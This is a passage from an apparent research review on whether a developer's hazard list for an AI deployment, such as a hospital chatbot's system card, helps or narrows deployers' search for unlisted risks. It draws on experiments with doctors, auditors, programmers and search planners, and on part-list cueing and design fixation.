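A catch-all has less support than its contents would have if someone named them separately. One way to express this is

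*s*(other) = *w* × (total support for the unnamed possibilities),

where *w* is normally less than 1. Take the full-form figures in the hospital example as measures of support. The three categories on the short form have a total of 45, and the unnamed possibilities have 55. If *w* is 1, "other" gets 55% of the incidents. If *w* is about 0.32, its support falls to 17.5, and its share is 17.5 / 62.5, or 28%, as in the partial-transfer column.

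The same calculation for the car experiment gives a *w* of about 0.19 for both groups of students, even though their trees lacked different branches, and about 0.35 for the mechanics. Students gave unnamed causes about a fifth of their usual weight, and mechanics gave them about a third. These figures are rough because the full tree had its own catch-all.

The discount may also depend on how convincing the named possibilities are. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. The five probabilities should have added up to 100%. The total was higher when the description contained more evidence against every suspect, which suggests that people thought less about the other four when the case against the suspect they were judging was strong. If hazards work the same way, which is a big extrapolation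 from a murder story, a system card with detailed test results for each risk might make readers discount the unlisted risks more than a bare list would.

### Doctors and search planners

Professionals make similar errors in their own fields. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same with a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

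Doctors given the short list assigned 50% on average to "none of the above", while those given the long list assigned 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" combined. The doctors with the short list also thought gastroenteritis about twice as likely as the others did (31% against 16%). Still, they clearly had some of the missing diagnoses in mind. Their answers imply a *w* of about 0.45, higher than the mechanics', perhaps because pain in that part of the abdomen makes almost any doctor think of appendicitis.

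One objection is that asking about a particular diagnosis is itself a hint that the diagnosis is plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by asking 149 medical students about a patient who had had a heart attack. Half estimated his chance of surviving his hospital stay, and half estimated his chance of dying during it. If the question alone raised the estimate, the two averages would have added up to more than 100%, but they added up to 99%. When 52 experienced doctors each judged one of four possible outcomes for the same patient, the averages added up to 164%, although the doctors knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. The excess appeared only when the alternatives included several possibilities that nobody had spelled out.

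The wording of a list can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students, and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. Half were given sinusitis as the only example, and the rest were given sinusitis and four other, more serious conditions. In the first group 20% recommended a CT scan of her head, compared with 32% in the second. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a hazard list that names one mild problem and adds that there may be others.

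When someone is lost in the woods, search-and-rescue planners divide the search area into segments and estimate the chance that the person is in each. They also routinely assign a probability to a catch-all, the "rest of the world", which means everywhere outside the area. They use these estimates to decide where to look first. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, says that the most common reason for failing to find a lost person in reasonable time is that the person had left the area and the planners were too slow to extend it.

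Hill gave 32 men with search-planning experience a map and a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. On average, they put the chance that the hunter had left the search area at 17%. Half of them then considered five routes by which he could have left, and their average estimate of that chance rose from 19% to 22%. The other half considered five segments inside the area, and their average fell from 16% to 14%.

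The difference was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners became more confident in the possibility they had examined in detail. Eight of these 11 came from the more experienced half, so experience gave no obvious protection. Thinking through each of the five exit routes had surprisingly little effect on planners' overall estimates. Those who did so gave the routes probabilities that totalled 72% on average, but returned to 22% when Hill asked about the rest of the world as a whole.

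Since the hunter was fictional, nobody can say whether 14% or 22% was the better answer. Searchers often miss a lost person on the first pass, so Hill also warns that planners could overrate the rest of the world and abandon the original area too early. A deployer could likewise focus so much on unlisted risks that it neglects the ones its developer has already found.

### A list that ends in "other risks"

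A row for "other risks" at the bottom of a form probably doesn't correct for what the form leaves out. The students in the car experiment had such a row and a written warning. Any figure that staff enter there is therefore a poor guide to how long they should keep looking. Suppose the hospital divides ten hours of analysis according to expected incidents. On the short form with partial transfer, "other" would get 2.8 hours, compared with 5.5 if the staff had transferred everything.

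The layout of the form could also distort their priorities. If the developer splits wrong medical information into four rows and puts everything to do with staff into one, the findings on split branches suggest that the hospital will overrate the risk of wrong information and underrate the risks involving staff. Naming a few categories inside "other" should help, but people sometimes judge a category *less* likely after reading atypical examples of it. "Other risks, such as a solar storm" might therefore be worse than "other risks" alone.

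The hospital might underrate the unlisted hazards and still find them. A nurse might put 5% beside "other risks" but, when a colleague asks for an example, immediately point out that the night-time nurse line closes at ten. Someone else might put 50% there out of caution and be unable to name a single hazard.

The comparisons in these experiments also limit what they can show about narrowing. The car study compared short trees with a full one, and Redelmeier and colleagues compared short lists of diagnoses with longer ones. Neither included people with no list, who might have forgotten the battery as well as the ignition system.

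## Do people given a list find fewer problems that are not on it?

Nobody appears to have compared deployers of frontier AI models who were given a hazard list with deployers who were not. The closest experiments involve medical students, auditors and programmers, and their results range from a clear drop in the number of unlisted problems found to no detectable drop.

### When the right diagnosis is not on the list

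Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, asked 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients, all short of breath and all played by the same actor. For each patient, students watched a 30-second video, ordered any of 30 available tests that seemed useful, and typed a final diagnosis.

Thirty students did only this. Another 31 also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they were considering. The remaining 29 did the same, but with an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses in front of them. The experimenters told these students that the right answer might not be on the list.

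The list came in two versions. One contained the right diagnoses for patients 1 to 3 but not 4 to 6, and the other did the reverse. Each of the six diagnoses was therefore on one version and missing from the other, so the difference between listed and unlisted diagnoses can't be due to their difficulty.

| Condition | Cases | Correct final diagnosis | Right diagnosis among those written down | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
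|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 180 | 49% | (not asked) | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| No list, but wrote down candidates | 186 | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List without the right diagnosis | 87 | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 87 | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

A list helped students a great deal when it included the correct diagnosis. When it did not, they did six percentage points worse than students with no list, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.602). After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimated the drop at three points (95% confidence interval from a 15-point drop to a nine-point rise).

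The experiment doesn't establish that the list narrowed anyone's search, but it doesn't rule out a serious loss either. The researchers chose the number of students to detect large effects. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need nearly 1,100 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 49% to 43%, and more if each student contributes several cases.

The diagnoses that students wrote down are a better parallel to hazard identification than their final answers, because a hospital can record any number of hazards, whereas a student has to settle on one diagnosis. The right diagnosis appeared in 66% of the lists written by students who had been given an incomplete list, compared with 69% for students who wrote down candidates without being given one. The gap was wider for the final diagnosis (43% against 53%). Students with an incomplete list may therefore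 have thought of the right answer nearly as often but passed over it more often. If deployers behave the same way, a developer's list would do less harm when staff are suggesting hazards than when they are deciding which ones deserve attention. With only 87 cases, this is no more than a possibility.

Students with the incomplete list were about ten points more confident than those with no list, after adjustment, although they were no more accurate. Some of the extra confidence may come from having done a more formal analysis. Students who only wrote down candidates also reported confidence about six points higher, though this increase was not statistically significant. Hospital staff who have filled in a long risk form might feel reassured for the same reason, whoever supplied the entries.

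Students with the incomplete list kept looking. They spent over a minute longer on each case than students without one, and ordered about as many tests (23 compared with 24).

The researchers point out that their patients had typical symptoms and that students may have failed on the hard cases because they lacked the knowledge. A hospital's own staff know things about their service that no list includes, so they might lose more than the students did if a list distracted them, but they might also be harder to distract.

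### How complete a list needs to be

These results make it possible to estimate how much of a problem a list must cover before it raises the reader's total. The condition given earlier was that *c* × (*pL* − *p*) must exceed (1 − *c*) × (*p* − *pU*). If the list helps with listed items and hurts with unlisted ones, this rearranges to

*c* > loss / (gain + loss),

where the gain is *pL* − *p* and the loss is *p* − *pU*. With the raw accuracy figures, the gain is 0.75 − 0.49 = 0.26 and the loss is 0.49 − 0.43 = 0.06. The break-even coverage is 0.06 / 0.32, or about 19%. If hazard analysts responded to lists as these students did, a list containing more than about a fifth of the relevant hazards would increase the number they found.

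The result depends heavily on which figures go in.

| Basis for the calculation | Gain on listed items | Loss on unlisted items | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis, compared with no list | 0.26 | 0.06 | 19% |
| Final diagnosis, compared with writing down candidates | 0.22 | 0.10 | 31% |
| Diagnoses written down, compared with writing down candidates | 0.20 | 0.03 | 13% |
| Adjusted estimates, compared with no list | 0.23 | 0.03 | 12% |
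| The same, with the loss at the bad end of its confidence interval | 0.23 | 0.15 | 39% |

At the most favorable end of the confidence interval there is no loss, and any list with at least one relevant item would help. The right comparison also depends on what the deployer would do without a list. A hospital that would have held a workshop and recorded its ideas resembles the students who wrote down their candidates, while one that would have talked about risks for ten minutes resembles the students who went straight to an answer.

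The two groups at the London warfarin clinic found 42% to 46% of each other's risks, counting partial matches, which is above all these thresholds. A developer's list that complete would probably raise a deployer's total. But the joint loss to deployer and developer, (1 − *c*) × (*p* − *pU*), has no break-even point. For a list that covers half the hazards, the loss is three in every hundred relevant hazards using the first row of the table and between seven and eight using the last.

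Severity can also reverse the result. Suppose ten hazards are relevant to the hospital's chatbot. Six are on the developer's list and are fairly minor, such as giving the wrong visiting hours. The four unlisted hazards would each do ten times as much harm as a listed one. Using the students' accuracy figures, staff who read the list find 6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.43, or about 6.2 hazards, while staff without it find 4.9.

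If each minor hazard counts as one unit of harm and each serious one as ten, the hazards total 46 units. Staff with the list find hazards worth 21.7 units, and staff without it find 22.5. With the list, staff find more hazards but slightly less harm, because the list covers 60% of the hazards but only 13% of the harm (6 of 46 units), which is below the 19% threshold. If the developer had listed the four serious hazards instead of the minor ones, the list would have looked better by harm than by number. Both calculations assume that serious hazards are as easy to find as minor ones, which nobody has measured here.

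### Reading the client's version first

Auditors are in a similar position to deployers, because much of what they read comes from the organisation they are examining. Part of their job is to check a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as requiring a second person to approve any payment to a new supplier. A missing control won't appear in the company's documentation, so the auditor has to notice its absence.

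Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009), in *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, gave this task to 395 experienced auditors. Some received a table of controls that the client had already completed, and others received a blank one. Some auditors in each group also received a flowchart of the business process.

Auditors given a flowchart and a blank table found significantly more missing controls than any of the other three groups, which didn't differ detectably from one another. The flowchart therefore helped only auditors who hadn't also been given the table with the client's answers. Among auditors without a flowchart, the client's table made no detectable difference, possibly because they had too little information with either table.

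Of these experiments, this one is most like a deployer reading a developer's document. The participants were experienced professionals, the material was presented as coming from the organisation that knew the system best, and the researchers counted only things that were missing. The hospital's equivalent of the flowchart would be a diagram of how a message gets from a patient to a nurse. Staff who trace the route and fill in their own table might notice that nobody reads the queue after ten at night. The experiment suggests that they would be less likely to notice this if the developer had already filled in the table.

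The auditors' task still differs from a deployer's in important ways. A missing control is a gap in a company's defences, which is related to a hazard but not the same. The client's table was also closer to a prefilled template than to a bare list. Auditors given the blank table had to write the analysis themselves, which may have helped them as much as not seeing the client's version. Deployers might rely on a developer's answers even more than auditors rely on a client's, because auditors have a professional duty to be sceptical of what clients tell them and deployers have no such duty towards developers.

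Forms sometimes help auditors find problems. In *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, 73 auditors assessed a system of controls, some by completing a questionnaire and others by writing a narrative. Those with the questionnaire correctly identified more weaknesses, though how many more depended on the auditor's experience. The paper's explanation is that the questions brought to mind knowledge the auditors already had.

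These two findings are compatible, because an auditor with a questionnaire still has to find out whether, for example, a second person approves payments, whereas a completed table already contains the answer. However, the main result of the questionnaire experiment combines all the weaknesses, so the auditors might have found more of the weaknesses that the questions pointed to and fewer of the others.

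### Checklists for fraud

Several other audit experiments concern "red flags", which are warning signs of fraud such as managers whose pay depends on aggressive sales targets. These experiments measure how risky an auditor thinks a company is rather than how many problems the auditor finds. They fall short of proving that checklists make auditors worse, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

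Chui (2010), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets*, describes a 2004 experiment by Asare and Wright with 69 auditors from three large firms. Asare and Wright based their case on Bausch and Lomb, which had inflated its revenue in 1993, partly through fictitious sales. Auditors who used a fraud-risk questionnaire rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors who didn't, even though the case contained fraud.

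Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made plan of checks. These auditors designed less effective plans for detecting the fraud than auditors who started from nothing. The study measured effectiveness against a plan from a panel of fraud specialists. This result is more relevant than the first to deployers who receive a template with the safeguards already filled in. A hospital with an unusual patient group may need safeguards that no general template contains, just as an unusual fraud calls for unusual checks.

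An older experiment by Pincus (1989) is harder to use because two accounts of its results conflict. She gave 137 auditors a case with or without fraud, and gave some of them a red-flag questionnaire. According to Chui, the questionnaire made no significant difference in the fraud case, but in the case without fraud its users rated the risk of fraud higher than other auditors did. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, reports that the questionnaire made no significant difference in the case without fraud, but that its users gave lower ratings in the fraud case. Both accounts are unfavourable to the questionnaire, but only Wood's would mean that it led auditors to overlook a real danger.

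Wood's own experiment tested whether a checklist makes auditors more sensitive to irrelevant information. She asked 140 senior auditors to rate the fraud risk at a fictional textbook publisher on a scale from 0 to 9. Half the cases were high in fraud risk and half were low. Some cases included irrelevant details, such as the company dropping one of its 11 holidays. Some auditors completed a checklist of 19 red flags as they read.

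| Average rating of fraud risk | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk case, relevant details only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High-risk case, with irrelevant details | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low-risk case, relevant details only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low-risk case, with irrelevant details | 4.82 | 5.37 |

Averaged over both cases, irrelevant details lowered checklist users' ratings by 0.63 points and raised other auditors' ratings by 0.15. Wood's figures don't really support her conclusion that the checklist impaired judgement even when the risk of fraud was high. In the high-risk case, the two groups gave almost the same rating when irrelevant details were included (6.50 and 6.60). Checklist users' ratings fell further mainly because they were nearly a point higher without those details, and a higher rating is the better answer in a high-risk case. In the low-risk case, checklist users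 who saw irrelevant details gave the lowest rating of all, but a low rating is arguably correct there.

Wood's experiment suggests that a checklist can make auditors more alert to danger when the warning signs match its entries and nothing distracts them. The experiment didn't include a type of fraud that no red flag describes, so it can't show what happens in that case.

### Reviewing code after someone else has

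In code review, programmers look for faults in a colleague's work before it goes into use. This is a convenient setting for studying the effects of lists because researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many each reviewer reports.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews from scratch. They started another third from a review written by GPT-4, and the final third from a review that identified every planted fault. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the participants that it was automatic.

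On average, GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults. Developers who started from these reviews submitted final versions with a median of 50%, so they added very little. Developers who had no help also found a median of 50%. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including one in a program that was supposed to convert numbers to base 16 but used base 8.

If the two groups found the same number of planted faults overall, any advantage aided developers had on the faults GPT-4 listed must have come with an equal disadvantage on the others, unless unaided developers would have found the listed faults just as often. As a rough illustration, if 42 of 100 planted faults were listed, developers who kept all 42 and ended up with 50 would have found only eight of the remaining 58, or 14%. If they kept four-fifths of the listed faults, they would have found about 28% of the rest.

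Some of GPT-4's omissions may have been hard for anyone to spot, so it isn't fair to compare those percentages with the 50% that unaided developers found overall. The calculation also mixes an average with a median. And the totals may not really have been equal, since the researchers' statistical model is uncertain enough that the odds of finding a planted fault could be anywhere from half to double those of an unaided review.

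Other measures show the same pattern. GPT-4's reviews raised 8.8 issues on average, including ones the researchers hadn't planted, and developers kept 7.1 of them. Their final reviews had 11.8 issues, so they had added about 4.7 of their own, compared with the 7.7 reported by developers working from scratch. Some of those 7.7 would have been on GPT-4's list, so the difference isn't all due to narrowing. The additional issues that GPT-4 contributed were also less serious on average than the planted faults.

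Reviewers with no help also looked in more varied places. Together they commented on 484 different lines of code, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. This matters if many deployers use the same model. If a hospital, a bank and a school all start from the same system card, they may look in the same places and miss the same hazards, whereas if they start without one, they may find different hazards and warn one another.

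Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so 42% is out of date as a measure of automated code review. The human reviewers' response is the more lasting result, and even a complete list didn't make them stop looking altogether. Developers who received all the planted faults kept nearly everything and added more than five issues of their own. They saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. Unlike the medical students, they didn't become more confident with either kind of supplied review.

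An earlier experiment found no narrowing. In *Primers or Reminders* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed code that contained several bugs. Some of them could see a previous reviewer's comment pointing out one bug. The researchers expected these developers to find more bugs of the same type and overlook other types.

The comment didn't make developers any less likely to find other types of bug. It helped them find a second bug of the same type, but only when reviewers rarely check for that type (code that doesn't guard against receiving an empty value). About 70% of the participants had shown signs of availability bias in a separate psychological test, so they weren't unusually resistant to suggestion.

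For deployers, this result is encouraging about unlisted hazards that resemble a listed one. A comment on one bug helped developers find a similar bug that nobody had pointed out. In the same way, hospital staff who read "invents a drug interaction" might go on to ask whether the chatbot could invent a clinic's emergency number. Entries that describe unfamiliar problems would be the most useful, since staff are likely to think of the familiar ones anyway.

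The two code-review experiments don't necessarily conflict. Spadini and colleagues showed people a single comment, while Tufano and colleagues gave them a whole review that they could have submitted unchanged. A system card with dozens of entries is more like the whole review. Spadini and colleagues may also have had too few participants to detect a moderate loss.

### Lists that name the very thing

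Lists of specific answers helped the medical students and the code reviewers find the listed problems. Checklists that tell people what to look for have helped less consistently.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review code containing two security weaknesses: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. One group received no special instructions. A second was told to concentrate on security. A third also had a security checklist, based on one from a well-known security foundation, and had to answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" for each item. The fourth had a shorter checklist that the researchers had tailored to the code and its weaknesses.

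Telling people to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to detect the two weaknesses. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, even though the tailored one covered exactly those weaknesses. The experiment didn't include any weaknesses that were missing from the checklists, so it can't show whether the lists drew attention away from other problems.

Older research on checklists for inspecting software is mixed. Braz and colleagues summarise one experiment in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students who read the code in their own way. Three other studies, two of them on written software requirements, found no significant difference. Braz and colleagues also mention an analysis of weaknesses reported by outside hackers, who were almost three times as likely to find a new weakness when the original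 programmers hadn't followed a security checklist. Careful programmers may be more likely to use checklists, so the checklist may explain only part of that difference.

Radiologists asked to check a scan for one suspected illness are also supposed to report anything else that looks important, but they often miss it. Psychologists have simulated this task in the laboratory with volunteers who had no medical training. Each volunteer memorised three specific pictures, such as a photograph of one car, and three broad categories, such as animals or fruit. They then searched screens of objects for any of the six. In one version, they missed 7% of the specific pictures and 35% of the objects that belonged to a category.

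The psychologists tried three remedies. Reminding people of the categories every ten screens made no difference. Asking first about the pictures and then separately about the categories didn't help either, and people spent only about a second on the second answer. A checklist beside each screen, with a "yes" and "no" box for every picture and every category, reduced misses in the categories to about 18%, but people took around 8.5 seconds per screen instead of about three.

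An "other risks" row at the end of a form resembles the second question, and staff may deal with it just as quickly. The successful checklist worked by listing every category and requiring an answer for each. A hospital could list "privacy" or "handovers to staff" in this way, but not a kind of hazard that nobody has thought to name.

These volunteers always searched for both the particular pictures and the categories, so there's no way to tell whether having the pictures in mind made them miss category objects. Finding a picture doesn't seem to have distracted them much. With the checklist, they missed about 18% of the category objects whether or not one of the pictures was also on the screen.

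### The experiments compared

The table separates the effects on listed and unlisted items where the experiments allow it.

| Experiment and task | Effect on listed items | Effect on unlisted items |
|---|---|---|
| Kämmer and colleagues: diagnosing breathless patients with a list of 17 diagnoses | 75% correct, against 49% with no list | 43% correct, against 49% with no list (not significant) |
| Bierstaker and colleagues: finding missing controls with the client's table or a blank one | Not measured | Fewer found with the client's table if auditors had a flowchart; no difference if they had none |
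| *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*: finding weak controls by questionnaire or narrative | More weaknesses found in total with the questionnaire | Included in the same total |
| Asare and Wright, as described by Chui: rating fraud risk with a questionnaire | Lower rating of a case that contained fraud | Not measured separately |
| Pincus: rating fraud risk with a questionnaire | Later accounts conflict | Not measured separately |
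| Wood: rating fraud risk with a checklist | Higher rating of the high-risk case when all details were relevant | Not measured |
| Tufano and colleagues: reviewing code from GPT-4's review | Most listed issues kept | Few planted faults added; probably a loss, of uncertain size |
| Spadini and colleagues: reviewing code with one earlier comment visible | Comment pointed out the listed bug; finding it again was not the test | More bugs of the same type found if reviewers rarely look for it; no change for other types |
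| Braz and colleagues: finding security weaknesses with a checklist | No significant gain beyond an instruction to look for security problems | Not measured |
| Laboratory search for pictures and categories | Misses in named categories fell from 30% or more to about 18% with a full checklist | Not measured |

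## Why might a list narrow a search, and when does it widen one?

The experiments on medical students, auditors and programmers gave mixed results, partly because a list can affect a search in several ways at once. It can make other hazards harder to remember, draw people towards variations on its entries, take up their time, make them doubt what they find, or give managers a reason to finish early. It can also remind people of something they already knew. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from tasks other than hazard analysis.

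### Blocked recall

After studying a list of words, people who see some of them again as a reminder usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no reminder. Psychologists call this part-list cueing. They measure it by comparing the two groups only on the words that the reminder left out. Comparing *pU* with *p* does the same for unlisted hazards.

*Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled 109 samples with 5,605 participants. In studies that compared separate groups of people, the reminder lowered recall by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. A typical person who saw it recalled about as much as someone at the 29th percentile of those who didn't. In published studies that tested the same people both ways, the drop was 0.45, but in 13 unpublished samples it was only 0.18, so the published figures may be too high. The number of words in the reminder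 made no detectable difference, and as few as four have produced the effect.

Wallner and Bäuml (2021), in *Self-paced part-list cuing*, describe three possible causes. The words shown may keep coming to mind and block the others, people may unconsciously suppress the others, or seeing some of the words may disrupt the order in which people had planned to recall them. As an example of the third cause, a nurse who looks for hazards by imagining a patient's day from the first message to the last might lose her place when she reads a list organized by type of risk.

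Subjects in the word experiments had memorised the material minutes earlier, but hospital staff learned most of what they know about their hospital months or years ago. Results for general knowledge are inconsistent. Pepe and colleagues describe one study in which seeing the names of some US states didn't impair recall of the rest, another in which it did, and a third in which reminders hurt recall for some subjects and improved it for others. The impairment also shrinks as more time passes between learning and recall. After half an hour or more, reminders have sometimes helped, possibly because they bring back the setting in which people learned the material. A developer's list may therefore block less of what staff know than the word experiments suggest.

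*Part-set cuing in option generation* (2009) studied a task closer to hazard identification, because people had to come up with possibilities instead of recalling a list. In the first of its four experiments, participants produced significantly fewer options when they saw some of the possible options as cues. Another experiment found the same in older adults.

### Fixation on examples

Designers who see an example solution tend to produce variations on it, and have sometimes copied even features that violated their instructions. Researchers call this design fixation. Because it involves how people invent ideas as well as how they remember them, a list could also narrow the search for hazards that nobody at the hospital has encountered before.

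Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?*. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to the examples and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel. The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples.

For a hospital, losing categories of hazard probably matters more than gaining novel examples. A designer needs only one good idea, so twenty variations on it can be enough. But a hazard analysis with twenty ingenious variations on "wrong medical information" is poor if it leaves out handovers to nurses.

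A simpler explanation for some apparent fixation may be that examples use up the obvious ideas before the search begins. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* considers this explanation alongside a study of sixteen mechanical engineering students. A developer's list may likewise leave only the harder hazards to find. This could also explain the novelty, since the remaining ideas are less common.

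The effect may also depend on the kind of example. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* that examples sometimes stimulate ideas, and propose that only some are restrictive. An entry such as "May give inaccurate medical information" leads people to add more entries about inaccurate information, while "A patient assumed the chatbot could see her medical record" might prompt staff to ask what else patients assume.

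Telling people not to copy examples may have little effect. In *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, 303 people worked on the same design problem with different examples and with instructions ranging from strongly encouraging copying to strongly discouraging it. The examples changed the number and type of ideas, but the instructions didn't. A sentence at the top of a system card asking deployers to think beyond the card's contents could have as little effect.

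### Checking, doubt and time pressure

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) proposes four mechanisms to explain what happens when safety engineers start from an analysis written by AI. A developer's list isn't an AI-written draft, but staff could respond to both in similar ways.

*Scope framing* means the draft determines what counts as a relevant failure. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics literature might draft a list that concentrates on collisions and mechanical faults and misses how someone with dementia would behave around the robot. Engineers who start from that draft find it harder to think of hazards that don't fit its categories.

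Engineers must divide their effort between checking the draft and searching for what it missed, a problem of *attention allocation*. They mostly check, because checking has a clear end and produces visible progress, while a search may turn up nothing.

*Confidence asymmetry* affects which of their own findings engineers keep. An engineer who thinks of a hazard will almost certainly keep it if the AI's draft also includes it, but may wonder why the AI left it out if the draft doesn't, and drop it.

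*Time compression* happens when managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule. The engineers then have less time for everything, which Siddique expects to worsen the other three effects.

The theory gives each mechanism a number and multiplies them together.

| Mechanism | Illustrative value | What the value means |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | 0.8 | Engineers can still think of 80% of the possible failures |
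| Attention allocation | 0.3 | 30% of their effort goes into independent search |
| Confidence asymmetry | 0.7 | They keep 70% of the findings that the draft lacks |
| Time compression | 0.6 | They have 60% of the original time |

The product is about 0.10, so an engineer who would have found 85% of the hazards alone would find less than 9% of the ones missing from the draft.

Siddique acknowledges that none of these values is a measurement and calls for experiments to measure them. The estimate behind the second value, that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on verification, is not a measurement either. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, support the general direction of the theory but not its numbers.

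The numbers may well be too pessimistic. In the experiment with 17 possible diagnoses, students whose list lacked the right answer were still 88% as accurate as students with no list. They had no manager cutting their time, but the other three mechanisms could have affected them.

The difference may arise partly because findings are proportional to time in the theory, whereas in practice the first ideas usually come fastest. Wallner and Bäuml asked 48 students to recall words for two minutes. The students had recalled 34% after 30 seconds, 43% after a minute and 49% by the end. On the curve the researchers fitted to these results, someone with only 30% of the time would still recall about three-quarters as much. This is only a rough comparison, because hazards are harder to find than words are to remember, and the hazards found last may be the most serious.

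The theory also leaves out any way a list could help engineers find unlisted hazards, because every factor in it can only reduce what they find. It can't account for the programmers who saw a comment about one bug and then found a second of the same type.

Each of the last three mechanisms has some separate evidence. The programmers who started from a finished review had to spend time checking it, and they added fewer issues of their own. The same could happen at the hospital. If staff have a two-hour meeting and spend three minutes on each of 30 listed hazards, they have half an hour left to look for others, and a longer list would leave less. This assumes that the meeting has a fixed length, however, and the medical students with a list took longer over each case.

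Some of the checking is also necessary. In a study Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. Current models are better, and a developer's own list should contain fewer errors, but the hospital still has to work out which entries apply to its patients.

The medical students' results also suggest that a supplied list may affect how much people doubt the diagnoses they are considering. Students who had written down the right diagnosis went on to choose it about 77% of the time without a supplied list, 84% when the supplied list included it, and 65% when the supplied list omitted it. These figures assume that correct final answers always came from the candidates students had written down. Confidence asymmetry would produce this pattern, but the groups were too small to establish it.

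There is less evidence about time pressure. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, observed that teams often turned to an AI tool when they were running out of time. One participant said that team members then became "less critical of what the tool said". That is one person's impression, but the same situation is likely at the end of a hospital risk meeting.

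### Aids that led people to find more

A very small hint can make people search harder. In *Anchor-based Goals and Personality Effects on Hazard Identification in Risk Assessment*, Fleming and England (2020) asked 72 British undergraduates to identify hazards in descriptions of four jobs: mechanic, hairdresser, newsagent and nightclub security guard. Half read that experts usually find at least two hazards in each description, while the other half were told at least eight.

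Two raters, who didn't know which number each student had seen, counted the valid hazards. Students who had read "eight" found an average total of 15.5 across the four jobs, compared with 11.0 for those who had read "two". They also wrote more, though they didn't take significantly longer. The descriptions contained 46 valid hazards, so the higher number raised recall from about 24% to 34%. No student found all the hazards in any job.

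Since every student saw one number or the other, the experiment can't show whether "eight" widened the search or "two" narrowed it. In a pilot without any number, people found 2.5 hazards per job, close to the 2.75 in the "two" group and well below the 3.88 in the "eight" group. This suggests that the difference arose mostly because "eight" widened the search, but only four people took part in the pilot.

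If numbers have this effect, the length of a developer's list might too. Staff who read a list of 60 hazards might expect to find many more, while staff who read a list of six might stop at seven or eight. Fleming and England's students didn't see any hazards, so they had a number to follow but no entries to copy or check.

Govers and colleagues tested a more substantial aid in workshops. They recruited 54 people from universities and companies, in ten teams, to think of an AI system's benefits and risks and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four a system for allocating kidneys to transplant patients. Half of the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, more ideas, real incidents or help grouping what they had written.

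| | Teams with AI | Teams without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion: risks | 96 | 80 | +20% |
| Chatbot companion: benefits, risks and mitigations | 242 | 163 | +48% |
| Kidney allocation: risks | 46 | 42 | +10% |
| Kidney allocation: benefits, risks and mitigations | 138 | 98 | +41% |

Govers and colleagues report 48% more impacts for the chatbot and 22% more for kidney allocation, but the counts in their results give 41% for kidney allocation. The increase in risks alone, the figure most relevant to hazard identification, was much smaller in both cases. That smaller increase could easily come from differences between teams, since only three teams with AI and three without worked on the chatbot, and two of each worked on kidney allocation.

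The tool apparently didn't replace people's own ideas. The teams that used it listed 380 impacts, fewer than a quarter of which came directly from the AI. Participants on those teams therefore contributed at least 285, compared with 261 from the teams without AI. With five teams on each side, this doesn't prove that the AI prompted participants to think of more impacts.

The extra risks weren't more novel. For the chatbot, raters judged the risks from AI-assisted teams to be more plausible, likely and severe. For kidney allocation, they found no such improvement, although the risks were more specific to that use. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and used AI regularly, so they may not have been good judges of what could go wrong in a transplant unit.

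Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while the risks people came up with themselves were more often about wider systems and long-term effects. This is a general observation from the workshops, without counts. If it holds elsewhere, an AI tool would miss much the same kinds of risk as the expert analyses of industrial plants did.

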